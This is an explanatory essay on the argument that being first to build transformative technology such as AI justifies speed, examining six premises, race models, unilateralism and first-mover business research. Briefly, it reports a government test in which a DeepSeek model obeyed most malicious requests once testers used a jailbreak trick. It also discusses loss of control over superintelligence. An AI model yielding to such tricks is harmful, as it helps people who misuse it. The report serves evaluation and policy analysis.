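# Does being first to develop a transformative technology justify speed?

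## The argument that being first justifies speed

The first-mover argument, common in technology policy, is that a firm, laboratory or country should develop a powerful technology fast because whoever develops it first gains a lasting say over how everyone else uses it. The argument is usually about transformative technologies, which people expect to change economies, military power or human life as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. In the 2020s the main example is artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States and China are the leading developers. A milder version concerns heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

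Donald Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When a reporter asked about slowing or regulating the industry, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but also worried about losing the country's edge.

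Other officials have made the case at greater length. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of Trump's advisers wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and that America must win the AI race as it won the space race. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects similar statements in order to dispute them. Vice President JD Vance feared that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, went furthest, telling the armed forces that in military AI "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what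 people want from it.

### The six premises

Statements like these run several claims together. Taken apart, they come to six.

1. Rivals are really competing. At least one other actor is trying to reach the same technology and could succeed.
2. Speed decides who is first. Moving faster changes the order in which the competitors arrive.
3. The lead lasts. The winner stays ahead long enough for the lead to matter.
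4. The lead gives a say over norms. Being ahead lets the winner influence how others use the technology.
5. This actor would use that say better than its rivals would.
6. The gain exceeds the risk that speed adds, such as accidents that more testing would have caught.

The conclusion depends on every premise. Without a rival, there is nobody to beat; a country might still hurry to get cures or growth sooner, but that is a different argument. If something other than speed decides who is first, such as chip supply or a rival's spies, hurrying adds danger without changing the order. A lead that closes in four months leaves little time to write rules, and even a lead of several years gives the winner no say if other countries take the product and ignore its maker's wishes. If the winner uses its influence no better than the loser would have, the world has taken a risk only to change which country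 leads. Even if the winner does use it better, the benefit can be too small to justify the added risk.

The premises are also matters of degree, and doubts about them compound. If each of the first five had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The real premises are not independent (a long lead also makes influence over norms more likely), so the figure is only an illustration. A figure this low does not defeat the argument, because a one-in-three chance of steering a transformative technology might justify a good deal of risk. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, can accept much worse odds. One side in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* reasoned this way, arguing that with so much to gain, an imperfect strategy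 today is better than a perfect one tomorrow.

Only the fifth premise, a judgement about whose conduct and values are better, gives one side in particular a reason to hurry. A Chinese official can accept the other five word for word and conclude that China should hurry. If each side makes that judgement in its own favour, both speed up, and they may end with the same gap between them and more risk than before.

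### First at what?

An actor can be the first to invent, deploy or regulate a technology. The term "first mover" covers both the inventor and the deployer, who are often different. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. A country can also write the first rules for a technology that others invent and sell. Proponents of speed tend to describe a race to invent a technology, but the benefits they cite tend to be those of deploying or regulating it first.

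A lead is the time the next developer needs to reach the leader's current level. Trump has called the American lead over China in AI tremendous, but Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, reported that experts measured it in months. A fast follower is a developer that stays close behind the leader by learning from it or copying it. Following can be a deliberate choice, made quickly. In its AI strategy memo, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) gave every branch 30 days to name at least three projects that would "fast-follow" the department's priority projects.

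A norm is a shared expectation about what people may do with a technology, whether or not any law states it. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, like the dimensions of a plug and socket. A country can get its technical standards adopted without gaining any influence over how people use the technology.

The Action Plan's sentence about "global AI standards" blurs this difference. Its clearest example is open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. The White House thinks such models "could become global standards" in parts of business and research, and wants leading ones "founded on American values". A standard in this sense is whatever most people build on, which has some value to its maker. But a customer who can modify a model can also modify its values, so wide use alone does not spread the maker's views on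 surveillance or free speech to the customer's country.

The plan also ties the prize to size, which is different from being first. It promises the prize to the "largest" ecosystem and identifies slow adoption, more than any shortage of models, as the bottleneck in the American economy. The remedy on the government's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* is to drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world. Experts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed the plan line by line in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Vivek Chilukuri recalled that Huawei often beat Western companies to contracts for 4G and 5G mobile networks because it sold financing, hardware, services and support in one package. He also saw a tension between making "dominance" the goal and asking allies to build on American technology, since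 foreign governments already fear depending on American suppliers. Both remarks bear on the fourth premise because price and trust can matter as much as technical rank.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May by Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models. Its central claim is that the political systems that produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for developing and using it. Anthropic's reasons concern repression and war. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic expects powerful AI to remove that limit. It also expects a government to deploy a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it. Its example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain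 them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

Anthropic describes four fronts in the competition: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption (who works them into the economy and the state), global distribution (whose chips and models the world economy runs on) and resilience (who stays politically stable through the change). It ranks intelligence highest because it expects capability to drive adoption and distribution. But it concedes that a government with slightly weaker models could compensate by spreading them faster and selling them cheaper. It also warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, because it expects an ongoing contest for advantage.

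Anthropic's argument for the second premise is that computing power decides who leads, and that the United States and its allies have far more of it. The company cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It argues that Chinese laboratories stay close by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and running distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on answers taken from a stronger one. Closing those channels, it argues, could extend the American lead, which it described in May as "at least several months", to between 12 and 24 months by 2028. Chinese developers would then not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would write the rules in the meantime.

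The fifth premise also has specific evidence behind it. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures compare how cautious laboratories are, but they do not show whether the American government or American companies would use a dominant position well.

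Support for the fourth premise is weaker. In its hopeful scenario, Anthropic outlines how a commanding lead could make the United States a more attractive partner, so that the coalition around it grows and sets global norms. Its real-world examples are China's exports of surveillance technology and the spread of Huawei equipment, which it describes as cheap and "good enough". Neither example shows a country gaining influence from a lead at the frontier.

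Anthropic asks governments for tighter export controls, action against distillation and promotion of American AI abroad. None of these requires American laboratories to test their models less. A lead can also grow because the follower slows down, so an argument for a lead is not automatically an argument for speed. Anthropic considers a close race a danger to safety, since companies under pressure release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei's later proposal for pacing fits this view. He wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he thinks American companies can slow only as far as their lead over China allows. Anthropic also sells frontier models, and it would gain customers if Chinese competitors lost access to chips.

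### A version without a race: genome editing

Kuntz (2022), in *Genomes*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made a related argument that the United States should allow some heritable genome edits and lead the effort to build international norms against the rest. Using a standard from a 2020 report by scientific advisory groups in the United States and the United Kingdom, she considered an edit legitimate only if it corrects a serious disease that has no other treatment. That excluded edits meant to make a child taller or more intelligent. She argued that even legitimate edits should wait until researchers understand the unintended changes that the editing tool CRISPR can cause.

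When Kuntz wrote, American policy did neither of these things. Each year Congress attached conditions to spending bills that stopped the National Institutes of Health from funding research on heritable edits in human embryos and barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering clinical trials. Private research remained legal, though it was hard to tell how much there was. Kuntz thought this was possibly the worst policy available because it blocked research that the scientists' own proposed norms would permit, included no diplomatic effort abroad, and drained the country of people who could detect or counter misuse elsewhere.

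She did not expect rivals to follow the rules. The equipment is cheap, the knowledge is widespread, and an inspector could hardly tell editing from the embryo screening that fertility clinics do every day, so nothing like nuclear inspection would work. She argued that norms would still help, because funders, journals and universities can withhold rewards from scientists who break them. Police and intelligence services could then concentrate on the remaining cases.

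Judged against the six premises, this claim is much smaller than the one about AI. Kuntz worried about China and thought time was short, but she described no race to produce the next edited child. She expected edits for complex traits to take generations, and thought robotic exoskeletons would help soldiers more and sooner. She argued for expertise, which a country can have without being ahead. He Jiankui, the first scientist known to have produced gene-edited babies, twin girls born in China in 2018, received a three-year prison sentence and widespread condemnation from his colleagues.

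### Three routes from technology to norms

The fourth premise does not specify how a lead would turn into influence. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Bill Drexel (2026) of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, distinguished three routes: breakaway dominance, encoded values and emergent control regimes.

Breakaway dominance means that one country pulls so far ahead that its power spreads everywhere, along with its culture and institutions. Industrial Britain is the usual model. On this view, the country that leads in technology also spreads its values, so values need no separate attention and moving faster than China matters most. Drexel thinks this is the default assumption in Washington, but he doubts it will come true because Chinese laboratories are fast followers that trail by months at a fraction of the cost. His doubt also depends on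 AI systems not improving themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes impossible to close.

Encoded values are choices that designers build into a product and that spread with it. A network's architecture can favour openness or control, and a developer can train an AI model to favour or avoid particular moral views. Chinese regulations require frontier AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and Drexel sees no comparably focused American effort. To spread its values this way, a country needs a clear idea of what it wants the technology to do, and buyers who choose its products. Being first helps only to the extent that it brings buyers. Drexel cites the internet as a warning, since American engineers designed it to resist central control and China built a system of surveillance and censorship on top of it.

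Emergent control regimes are rules and institutions that rival powers negotiate over time, often grudgingly. The precedent is nuclear weapons, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, test bans and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In such regimes, a country gains influence by drafting a workable agreement and getting the credit for it, as the United States did with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953. Having built the technology strengthens a country's position in the negotiation, but being a few months ahead of another capable power adds much less, because both have to sign.

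Only breakaway dominance makes speed the overriding priority. Drexel does not conclude that the United States should stop competing, and he calls it indispensable that America got the atomic bomb before its adversaries. But he objects that the hope of dominance draws attention away from the other two routes, which deserve more of it. Kuntz's proposal for genome editing falls under control regimes, as does the diplomacy that Anthropic hopes a large lead would make easier.

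### Which evidence tests which premise

No single kind of evidence can settle all six premises, and each kind has a characteristic weakness.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Where that evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rivals are competing | Government strategies, budgets, what rival laboratories release | Officials may exaggerate a rival's aims, and racing can provoke a race |
| 2. Speed decides who is first | Mathematical models of races; data on chips, money and talent | A model's result follows from its assumptions |
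| 3. The lead lasts | Studies of early firms; historical cases; measured gaps between AI models | Pioneers that failed early leave few records; past gaps may not predict later ones |
| 4. The lead gives a say over norms | Histories of standards, nuclear weapons and the internet; genome editing since 2018; how practices spread between AI companies | Few cases, each with several causes |
| 5. This actor would do better | Records of conduct; tests of AI models' behaviour; moral argument | The people judging often belong to one of the sides |
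| 6. The gain exceeds the added risk | Estimates of accident risk and of the cost of delay; experiments on AI models; moral argument | Nobody has observed the worst outcomes |

Some findings weaken two premises at once. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Copying of this kind shortens a lead, which weakens the third premise. It also means that a leader who accelerates speeds up the follower, which weakens the second.

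The same two authors grant that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, heavy investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a published paper. By emphasising chips, Anthropic is in effect betting that AI is, or with the right export controls could become, a similar technology. Arbel and Tokson partly agree. They expect the ultimate bottlenecks to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and they allow that a sustainable lead may depend on chips, data centres and power generation. But they think that new AI methods leak quickly, through papers, access to the models and the poaching of researchers, and that China may have the advantage in electricity.

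## Mathematical models and simulations of technology races

When one developer hurries, its rivals may hurry too, so studying one developer alone cannot show what speed achieves. Researchers have modeled technology races using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and some have also asked people to play the races out. Their work is mainly relevant to two of the six premises, that speed decides who is first and that the gain exceeds the added risk.

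### Trading safety for position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Later modellers still build on this model.

1. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu).
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
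4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 therefore causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

The parameter µ determines how much skill counts. When µ is small, the teams are close in capability, so a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions. Dropping precautions gains a team little when µ is large.

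Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In these terms, Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is a claim that enmity should be high. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

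Suppose that µ and enmity are both 1, and that two teams, A and B, have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which both teams know. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and B can win with any safety level below 0.7. So A cuts its safety level until B has nothing to gain by undercutting it. To match A's score, B must accept a safety level 0.3 lower than A's. Once A is down to 0.3, B would have to go to 0, which means certain disaster, and B gains nothing by swapping A's victory for a disaster. A therefore wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

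In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A could keep a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster would be 40 per cent. If it were 0.3 or lower, A could take every precaution and still win.

A would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution, so the rush added risk without changing the order. This is true throughout the model, because the most capable team always comes first in equilibrium, and it counts against the second premise. But if A slowed down alone, B would overtake it, which is the core of the competitive case for speed. If A insisted on full precautions, B would win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 per cent to about 30. A rejects that outcome only because, at full enmity, it sees no value in B's success.

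Armstrong and colleagues then varied what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from their formulas and averaged over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
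| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every column, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than risk-taking. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might sometimes do better to keep their progress private, but noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and so to reach an agreement. They also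 suggested merging teams and reducing enmity through shared discoveries or joint projects.

### When self-interest favours stopping

In that model, the worst disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dropped this limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and asked when two self-interested states would each stop developing artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

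Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses has none. The better choice depends on four quantities.

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of an uncontrolled system, C, is measured against the value of a safe win, which is 1. If C is 5, a catastrophe is as bad as five safe wins are good.
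- Uncertainty, σ (sigma), is how far the unknowns of the technology, rather than capability, decide who wins.
- The capability gap is the leader's advantage. Racing against a rival that pauses is equivalent to adding 0.15 to one's own capability.

If two states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, a state that pauses while the other races has only an 18 per cent chance of winning. Even so, the formulas imply that pausing is better than racing once C exceeds about 1.6 if the rival pauses, or about 8.9 if the rival races. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6, and both pause without needing a treaty when it is above 8.9. Between those values, each would pause if it were sure that the other would, so the outcome depends on trust and on whether each can check what the other is doing.

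These thresholds fall as uncertainty rises or the winner's advantage shrinks.

| Two equal states | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If one state instead has an advantage of 0.2, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 as before, the leader does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, once C exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Opponents of a pause fear this outcome, and it does lower the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 62 per cent. The leader still prefers to pause, because racing would add its own 15 per cent risk to a contest that it will probably win anyway.

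Anyone who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence could end civilisation will put C far above 9, which implies that a state should stop even if no other state does. But governments act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the White House made winning the race its declared aim, so it is a poor guide to what the American government now believes.

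The 15 per cent is also a judgement, based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. The race in the model also ends when one state succeeds. In reality, the losing state could go on to build its own system, with its own chance of losing control of it, so the winner's caution would protect the world less than the model implies.

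### Companies that release too early or too late

Companies also have to decide when to put a product on sale. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now, or test it privately for the first of two periods and then decide. Release always reveals whether the system is safe, while testing catches an unsafe system only some of the time. A company with a safe system earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. A company that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system.

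In the model, a company that releases first keeps more than half the market when the other arrives later, because it has gathered data from users or because customers find it a nuisance to switch. A fault in one company's system also makes a fault in the other's more likely, since AI companies build on similar methods.

A company can then gain by releasing prematurely. Suppose that tests are perfect, that each system has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, that the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and that a company loses 1 if it releases an unsafe system. Releasing at once loses 0.10 on average (0.45 minus 0.55), and free testing would have revealed the same information. The companies would do best collectively if both waited. But if the first mover keeps 90 per cent of the later market, the extra share is worth 0.18 to it on average, which outweighs the loss. Both companies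 therefore release untested systems, whatever each expects the other to do.

If the first mover keeps 70 per cent of the market, the extra share is worth 0.09. Neither company would release alone, but each would if it expected the other to, because entering together splits the market and halves each company's loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the first mover keeps only 60 per cent, the extra share is worth 0.045, and both companies wait.

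The opposite problem appears when tests are weaker and companies could learn from a rival's release. Suppose that a system has a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, that tests catch three-quarters of unsafe systems, and that the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market. If one company released its system while the other watched, the first would earn 0.04 and the second 0.16, for a total of 0.20. Neither wants to go first, so neither releases in the first period, and together they earn about 0.14.

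Competition can therefore speed companies up or slow them down, depending on how much of the market the first company to release can keep and how much a later one can learn by watching. A delay that lowers the companies' profits may still benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that both companies should usually wait when the possible harm to society is large. They see a case for regulating releases directly because making companies liable for more of the harm would help but would not remove the reward for releasing first.

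Their most generous assumption is that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does any further harm. That fits a faulty chatbot or driverless car, but not an open-weight model, which its maker cannot recall, or the loss of control that Roussel and colleagues have in mind.

### The unilateralist's curse

Someone may also act too early without any rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can carry out a project alone, and they disagree only about whether it is a good idea. Each member's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error, and a member acts if the estimate is above zero.

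Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it is harmful, and the errors in people's estimates of that value have a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone would go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. The person who acts is the one who most overrates the project, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In one imagined case, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because the twentieth sprays. He Jiankui's decision to produce gene-edited babies may be a real example.

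One of their historical cases closely resembles the first-mover argument. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and a very powerful explosion, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

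Each person can correct for the bias by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high someone's estimate of a project's value should be before they act on it. If the project is as likely to be good as bad, and everyone follows the same rule, the threshold is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. Voting also reduces the bias, because the middle opinion is less extreme than the most enthusiastic one. More generally, they propose a "principle of conformity", under which people able to act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias.

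They also raise a serious objection to it. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this objection to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards action. They suspect that modern science, which gives prizes for being first, no longer needs that bias. Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes the common belief that the curse automatically affects any group of agents. This objection is fair, since people who allow for the curse in the way just described largely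 escape it.

Two assumptions limit what the curse implies for AI. The first is that errors are independent, but AI developers read the same papers and may all be wrong in the same direction, in which case adding more developers changes little. The second is that the project is worth the same whoever carries it out. Proponents of speed reject this when they say that AI would be good in American hands and bad in Chinese ones. But each side's confidence in itself is also an estimate, and the side that most overrates itself is the most likely to act on it.

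### People and machines playing the race

Simulation exercises have players make decisions in real time, which allows for deceit, alliances and panic that equations leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game that three facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort, in secret if it likes. The facilitator works out the results. The final stage is "radically transformative AI", with effects comparable to those of farming or the steam engine. A dice roll determines whether a system is safe.

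No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players came from AI safety and policy, and their teams had often spent earlier turns telling governments how much safety mattered.

In the games, several teams often reached the final stage on the same turn. Research theft was among the most common events, and a bloc that was behind in research but strong in hacking could catch up at the last moment. In quite a few games, the runner-up launched an attack to stop the leader. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, somebody usually cheated. Outcomes were best when players built trust early and agreed on strong ways to check compliance, or paused before developing the most advanced systems. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States,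 came to think that a Chinese victory with guarantees for Western self-government would be far better than a catastrophe.

The facilitators acknowledge that these are recollections. They designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the findings also partly reflect the rules. For example, the facilitators observed that governments were slow, but they had written the rules so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early. Players also had formal victory conditions and faced no real consequences for refusing to delay. It is still striking that people who worried about AI risk in their own careers behaved this way when they were trying to win for a team.

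Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a controlled experiment with 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 units against 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 against 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two players split the prize if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

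At the 90 per cent level, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. People still chose Unsafe often. The results supported neither of the two preregistered predictions. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

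When the researchers went back through the data, they found other patterns, the strongest of which was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of playing Unsafe in the next round by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. The paper's title is based on this weaker finding, which was just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Since each move depends on everything before it, neither pattern proves cause and effect.

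The imitation result fits the claim that one developer's haste spreads to the next, but it comes from strangers playing for small sums, and the danger in the game fell only on the player who took the risk. In an AI race, others would suffer too. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt everybody, or less careful if others would bear the harm.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players with seven language models and extended the same game to as many as five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that some recalled the rules well but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected winnings. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or only changing the labels for the two moves, could change what a model did later in the race. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play reacted differently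 to rivals and to falling behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Simulated races between AI players are therefore weak evidence about how governments or companies would behave, at least until their designers have shown that the players can follow the game.

### The size of the prize

In all of these race studies, the researchers chose the size of the prize for winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful, and Choi and colleagues set the first mover's market share as an input. In the experiment, winning paid 100 units, while a round paid about 1 or 2. Models of how fast a single decision-maker should go leave out rivals, so they have no prize for beating one.

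In the moratorium model, much depends on this choice. With two equal states, σ at 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1, a state should keep racing against a racing rival unless an uncontrolled system would be about nine times as bad as a win is good. If the advantage is 0.1, the threshold falls just below zero, and the state does better to pause whatever the rival does and however small the harm from an uncontrolled system. Roussel and colleagues treat the winner's advantage as an input and do not estimate it, so a government can get either answer from the same equations.

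The models also end when someone wins and receives a payoff, so they don't cover what happens afterwards, such as whether other countries adopt the winner's rules. The players are usually identical and equally hostile to each other, so the models cannot show whether one would be a better steward of the technology. In the models of rival teams and states, precautions always slow development. If careful developers also made more reliable products, or won customers and allies by being trusted, the trade-off between safety and speed would be smaller than the models imply, and the race less dangerous.

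## Studies of early firms, technical standards and regulators

The race models take the value of winning as given. Business researchers have tried to measure it by comparing companies that opened a market with those that entered later. Most of the markets they study sell things like groceries, appliances and phone contracts, so the stakes are far smaller than in a race for AI, but there are decades of outcomes to compare. Political scientists and lawyers have studied the related question of who gets to write the rules.

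### Why going first might pay

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed the evidence in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the paper that made the phrase popular. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they named four mechanisms behind such advantages and advised readers to be suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming its mechanism.

- Technology. A pioneer can stay ahead if it keeps its methods secret, patents them, or cuts its costs through experience faster than its rivals can. Samsung led several generations of memory chips by putting the high profits from the start of each generation into the next one.
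- Scarce assets. The first company can take the best sites, the raw materials or the most prominent place in customers' minds.
- Switching costs. A customer who has trained staff on one product and bought software to go with it has to pay again to leave.
- Network effects. Some products become more useful as more people use them, which favours whoever has the most users.

Anthropic's argument about chips is a claim about scarce assets.

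Followers have advantages too. They can copy, and they let the pioneer pay for educating customers and finding out what works. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of what the pioneer had spent, and that they had duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years. Followers can also wait until the industry settles on a design, while a pioneer has to choose one before anyone knows what customers want. Later technology can leave the pioneer behind. Docutel sold the original automatic teller machines but lost its place in the market once banks wanted computer systems for moving money electronically. A company with a successful product may also hesitate to launch a better one that would take sales from it.

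Lieberman and Montgomery think the drawbacks of being first often outweigh the benefits. The average time competitors took to follow a major new product also fell, from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986.

### Counting the pioneers that failed

Until the early 1990s, most studies found that pioneers did well. Many relied on a database called PIMS, in which managers described their own businesses. Pioneers in the database held about 29 per cent of their markets, roughly twice the share of late entrants, and almost half were market leaders.

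Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these figures described the wrong companies. The database covered only surviving businesses. It also relied on one person in each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 per cent of the businesses claimed to have been. As the real pioneers failed and people forgot them, successful latecomers could come to think of themselves as first.

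Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books, looking to accounts written while each market was young, to find out who had first sold a product in each of 50 categories. This method can correct false memories. In the 1960s, for example, the financial press called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

In 14 of the categories, such as soap and flour, the trade was too old for anyone to identify the first seller. The authors had chosen more than half of the remaining 36 in ways that favoured pioneers. Twelve came from a list of brands that had led their markets in 1923 and mostly still led in 1983, and seven had a famous supposed pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid. The table compares the first company to sell in each category with the early leader, the company with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

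| | Failed | Average market share | Still the market leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to sell | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| Early leader | 8% | 28% | 53% |

The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, or five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. Trommer's Red Letter was on sale 14 years before Miller Lite, and Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers. Only four pioneers still led their markets, and Golder and Tellis thought that Crisco, a vegetable shortening, was the only one that clearly owed its position to having been first. (Coca-Cola was another of the four, but its original recipe contained cocaine, which may have helped to bring customers back.)

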